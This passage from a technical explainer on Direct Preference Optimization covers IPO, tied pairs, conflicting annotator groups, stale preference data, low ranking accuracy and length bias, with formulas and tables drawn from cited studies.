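A reward model is trained with the same loss as DPO, so it would also need an infinite gap in scores to fit such a label. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF is less affected in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which then underfits the labels. Its scores stay finite, so the drift penalty still has an effect when PPO trains the policy. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

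Their solution, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), aims to maximise the probability that people prefer the policy's response, minus the usual penalty for drift. A probability cannot exceed 1, so no single pair can outweigh the penalty. With $h$ for the chosen response's log ratio minus the rejected one's, the loss for a pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \Big(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

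Training aims for a fixed gap and corrects the model if it overshoots. At $\beta = 0.1$ the target is 5, which means making the chosen response $e^5$, or 148, times as likely relative to the rejected one as it was under the reference model. If people disagree about a pair and the dataset contains all their votes, the gap that minimises the average loss is smaller. Here are the ideal gaps at $\beta = 0.1$ for a pair considered on its own:

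| Share choosing A | DPO | IPO |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 60% | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| 75% | 11.0 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 22.0 | 4.0 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 100% | Infinite | 5.0 |

DPO more than doubles the gap when support for A rises from 90% to 99%, even though few people have changed their minds. IPO increases it by less than a quarter.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on toy problems. One problem had three possible responses and one recorded choice for each pair: A over B, B over C and A over C. DPO put all the probability on A at every strength of the drift penalty they tried. IPO stayed close to the reference model when the penalty was strong.

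Evidence on IPO from language models is mixed. IPO limited drift better than DPO on Reddit summaries, but it made Zephyr much worse in the Arena experiment. In Chowdhury and colleagues' test with 40% wrong labels, IPO ended at 0.82, below ordinary DPO. That result is less surprising given that random errors shrink every IPO gap by the same factor, $1-2\varepsilon$, which is equivalent to using a higher $\beta$. IPO prevents overconfidence but does not restore the signal that wrong labels weaken.

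### Ties

Developers usually drop tied pairs before DPO or reward-model training because the Bradley-Terry model has no outcome for a tie. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) replaces Bradley-Terry with two existing statistical models that include ties as a third outcome.

The first model, which Rao and Kupper published in 1967, assumes that a judge can't perceive differences below some threshold. With the setting that Chen, Yang and colleagues used, the probability that A wins is $\sigma(z - \log 3)$, where $z$ is now the margin in favour of A. Two equally good responses tie half the time, and each wins a quarter of the time. At a margin of 2.20, A wins 75% of the time, ties 21% and loses 4%. The second model, by Davidson, gives A a 56% chance of a win, 38% of a tie and 6% of a loss at that margin.

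For pairs with a winner, the Rao-Kupper loss is ordinary DPO with a fixed offset, similar to the offset that Amini and colleagues based on ratings. For tied pairs, both new losses pull the margin towards zero. Ordinary DPO would instead treat a tie as a win for whichever response happened to be marked as chosen.

To test this on Reddit summaries, the researchers needed ties, which OpenAI's comparisons don't include. They trained a model with DPO on all the pairs, then treated the pair with the smallest margin for each post as a tie, even though a person had chosen a winner. This gave about 14,000 ties, or 15% of the data. DPO trained without these pairs produced better summaries at almost every level of drift from the reference model, according to a small automatic judge. Training with them kept the model closer to the reference. The new losses could include the ties without making the summaries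 worse.

The experiment therefore shows that DPO can do better without the human labels that are hardest for it to fit. It gives little evidence about pairs that people would call equal. When Meta trained Llama 3, it also left out pairs in which neither response was clearly better. But OpenAI found that dropping the less confident labels did not improve its reward model, so the benefit may depend on the training method or on how the pairs are chosen.

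### When groups want different things

Annotators can also disagree because they have different values, in which case nobody has made a mistake. Imagine that 60% of annotators belong to a group that prefers answer A to answer B 90% of the time, and the other 40% prefer B to A 90% of the time. In the pooled data, A wins

$$0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 58\%$$

of comparisons. The fitted margin is 0.32, a faint preference for A, although each group has a strong preference with a margin of 2.20 one way or the other. The single score describes no one.

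DPO then turns this slight preference into a nearly certain choice. If the reference model gave A and B equal probability, the ideal policy at $\beta = 0.1$ favors A by odds of $(58/42)^{10}$, or about 25 to 1. It produces A 96% of the time, so the 42% of annotators who prefer B almost never get the answer they want. At $\beta = 0.5$, it would produce A 66% of the time.

Pairwise choices also conceal how much is at stake for each group. Suppose A is a joke that the larger group finds somewhat funnier than B, with a score gap of 2, while the smaller group finds it offensive, with a gap of 5 in favour of B. A wins 88% of the first group's votes and under 1% of the second's, which makes 53% overall. Yet the average of the gaps, $0.6 \times 2 - 0.4 \times 5 = -0.8$, favours B. A person can only vote once on a pair, however strongly they feel. (This assumes that one can compare the scores of different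 people, which is open to question.)

Using PPO would not solve this problem, because a standard reward model averages over groups with different preferences just as DPO does. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proved that DPO and RLHF have the same ideal policy even when people's choices don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, provided the best-fitting scores are finite.

Correcting for noise would make this problem worse. In the first example, two randomly chosen annotators agree only 51% of the time. The calculation that gave a 16% error rate for OpenAI's researchers would give 42% here, and rDPO with that setting would treat all of the minority's labels as noise.

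Asking the same annotators again would distinguish error from disagreement. If each annotator judged the pair twice, independently, their two judgments would match 82% of the time, far more often than judgments from different annotators. Few preference datasets contain repeated judgments, so developers usually can't make this distinction.

If the dataset records who made each choice, a developer can fit separate scores for each group or train the model to respond differently to different users. Someone still has to decide how to weigh the groups when the model can give only one answer.

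Giving annotators different instructions can create conflicting preferences in a dataset, just as differences in their values can. This happened in HH with the helpfulness and red-teaming tasks. Anthropic labelled the two sets separately, so a developer can at least choose how to mix them, which isn't possible with anonymous votes.

### Pairs that age as the model changes

Human labels take time to collect, and by the end of training the model may no longer write responses like the ones people compared. A reward model can still score the new responses, though less reliably, while DPO learns only from the text in its preference pairs.

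Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, analysed how the two sides of the pairs shape the result. For a given prompt, let $\pi_w$ be the distribution of chosen responses and $\pi_l$ that of rejected ones. If the two are drawn independently, the ideal DPO policy is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

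DPO makes a response more likely if it is chosen more often than it is rejected. If a good response isn't in any of the pairs, the data contains no signal to raise its probability.

Pan and colleagues then varied the quality of the chosen and rejected responses. They started from an 8-billion-parameter SFT model from the Tülu 3 family and gathered five responses to each of 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback and 4,603 from Open Assistant 2. A reward model ranked the five responses to each prompt. The table shows length-controlled AlpacaEval scores.

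| Chosen response | Rejected response | Open Assistant 2 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| No DPO | – | 12.7 | 12.7 |
| Best | Worst | 20.9 | 36.5 |
| Best | Low | 19.2 | 34.5 |
| Best | Medium | 19.3 | 34.2 |
| Best | High | 19.6 | 33.6 |
| High | Worst | 17.4 | 30.9 |
| Medium | Worst | 17.0 | 26.7 |
| Low | Worst | 15.2 | 25.8 |

On UltraFeedback, making the chosen response worse lowered performance by up to 10.7 points, while making the rejected response better lowered it by at most 2.9. In a separate test that kept the chosen responses the same, widening the quality gap by changing the rejected ones raised performance by only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

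This is good evidence that the chosen responses matter more, but all the preference labels came from a reward model. It also conflicts with Ivison and colleagues' finding that UltraFeedback responses from stronger models did not make better training data. Their subsets were smaller, and they averaged scores over many benchmarks that DPO hardly affects, so they might have missed a difference that shows up on AlpacaEval.

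DPO models clearly beat the chosen replies on HH, which counts against Pan and colleagues' stronger claim that a model can't be expected to do much better than its chosen responses. Their own formula also allows such an improvement. Suppose a good habit, such as giving a direct answer, appears in 20% of chosen replies, 10% of rejected replies and 15% of the reference model's replies. At $\beta = 0.5$, the habit would appear in 47% of the ideal policy's replies.

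They also proved that DPO comes close to plain imitation when the chosen responses are fixed and the current model writes the rejected ones. In their experiments, a model trained to imitate the best UltraFeedback responses scored 35.8, and one trained with this form of DPO scored 37.6. Imitation did not help on the Reddit summaries, where many chosen texts were no better than what the SFT model could already write. When people have chosen between two mediocre responses, most of the useful information is in how the two differ.

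Adding fresh responses from the model can improve DPO results without making up for a poor dataset. When Pan and colleagues replaced 10% of the data with pairs whose rejected responses came from the model itself, the AlpacaEval score rose from 34.5 to 39.4 with high-quality chosen responses, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 with low-quality ones. Replacing 20% brought no further gain.

Most other evidence that fresh responses help also depends on AI labels. On HH, new replies labelled by a reward model closed about 60% of the gap between DPO and PPO. The most direct solution is to collect new human comparisons, as Meta did in each of Llama 3's six rounds, but Meta changed too many other things between rounds to isolate how much the new labels helped.

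Some methods use a fixed set of human labels to train a policy on new responses. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) trains a reward model on the labels, then trains the policy so that the difference between its implicit rewards for any two responses matches the reward model's. These responses don't need human labels, so the policy can train on far more of them than humans have labeled. The paper acknowledges that this reintroduces a weakness of RLHF, since noisy preferences can still mislead the reward model. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) extended IPO in a related way with IPO-MD, which samples responses during training but keeps the sampling close to the reference model.

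### Why the rejected response often stays more likely

Even after training on preference pairs, a model often doesn't give the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured *ranking accuracy*, the share of pairs in which the chosen response is at least as probable as the rejected one. Most of the preference-trained models they tested scored below 60% on common datasets, including HH, SHP and UltraFeedback.

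This is because DPO only shifts the odds set by the reference model. If the reference model gives the rejected response a log-probability that is higher by $c$, the loss for the pair must fall below $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$ before the trained model ranks the chosen response higher. The table shows how far the loss must fall from its starting value of 0.693 when $\beta = 0.1$.

| Reference model's lead for the rejected response ($c$) | Loss needed | Confidence in the label |
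|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 0.474 | 62% |
| 20 | 0.127 | 88% |
| 50 | 0.0067 | 99.3% |

A lead of 50 is not unusual for long replies. Some of the HH pairs that Chen, Malladi and colleagues plotted had leads in the hundreds. They trained three models on HH. When one of them, Pythia-2.8B, reached its lowest validation loss, fewer than 10% of the pairs that started in the wrong order had switched to the right one. More switched later, after the model had begun to overfit.

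Label noise further limits how many wrongly ranked pairs DPO corrects, as it should. If 16% of labels are wrong, a well-calibrated model should never assign more than 84% probability to a label being correct. At $\beta = 0.1$, that is enough to overturn a log-probability lead of at most about 17. IPO's target is only 5, so it would correct even fewer pairs. A ranking accuracy near 100% on HH would be a sign of memorisation, because the test labels contain errors too.

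Policies trained with PPO also have this limit. Llama 2 7B Chat, which Meta trained with reinforcement learning, ranked only 40% of pairs correctly in AlpacaFarm's validation data, about the same as two DPO models at 42%. A reward model doesn't have this limit because its scores don't start from a language model's probabilities.

Win rates can still rise because they measure the quality of the model's new replies. In most pairs, the model would almost never write either response word for word, so their order has little direct effect on its output. Training on them also shifts general tendencies, such as how often the model answers directly or invents details, which affect everything it writes. Training that changes the log ratio by 10 may leave a pair in the wrong order and still noticeably improve new replies.

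Chen, Malladi and colleagues tracked ranking accuracy and the win rate against the reference model while training Pythia-2.8B. Both rose early on, but as the model moved further from the reference model, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. The same happened when they reduced the reference model's influence in the loss, which made wrong rankings easier to correct but produced worse replies. They suspect that moving too far from the reference model damages the general writing ability the model gained in its original training.

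### Longer responses

Length affects these rankings because each additional token lowers the probability of a text. People tend to choose the longer response, so the chosen one is often less probable just because it is longer. Dividing log probabilities by length raised the accuracy of the AlpacaFarm models from 40–42% to 53–54%, which is still not far above chance.

Length can also distort what DPO learns, because the log ratio of a response is a sum over its tokens. If training raises every token's log probability by 0.01, the log ratio rises by 1 for a 100-token response and by 3 for a 300-token response. When the chosen responses are mostly the longer ones, this small change lowers the loss on many pairs, whatever the responses contain.

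Reward models also learn that people like long answers, as OpenAI's did, so switching methods wouldn't remove the length bias that comes from the labels. In DPO and similar losses only, the sum over tokens can also add length bias, depending on the data. Length strongly influenced the smaller models trained on Reddit summaries, but DPO on NVIDIA's carefully labelled comparisons made responses shorter.
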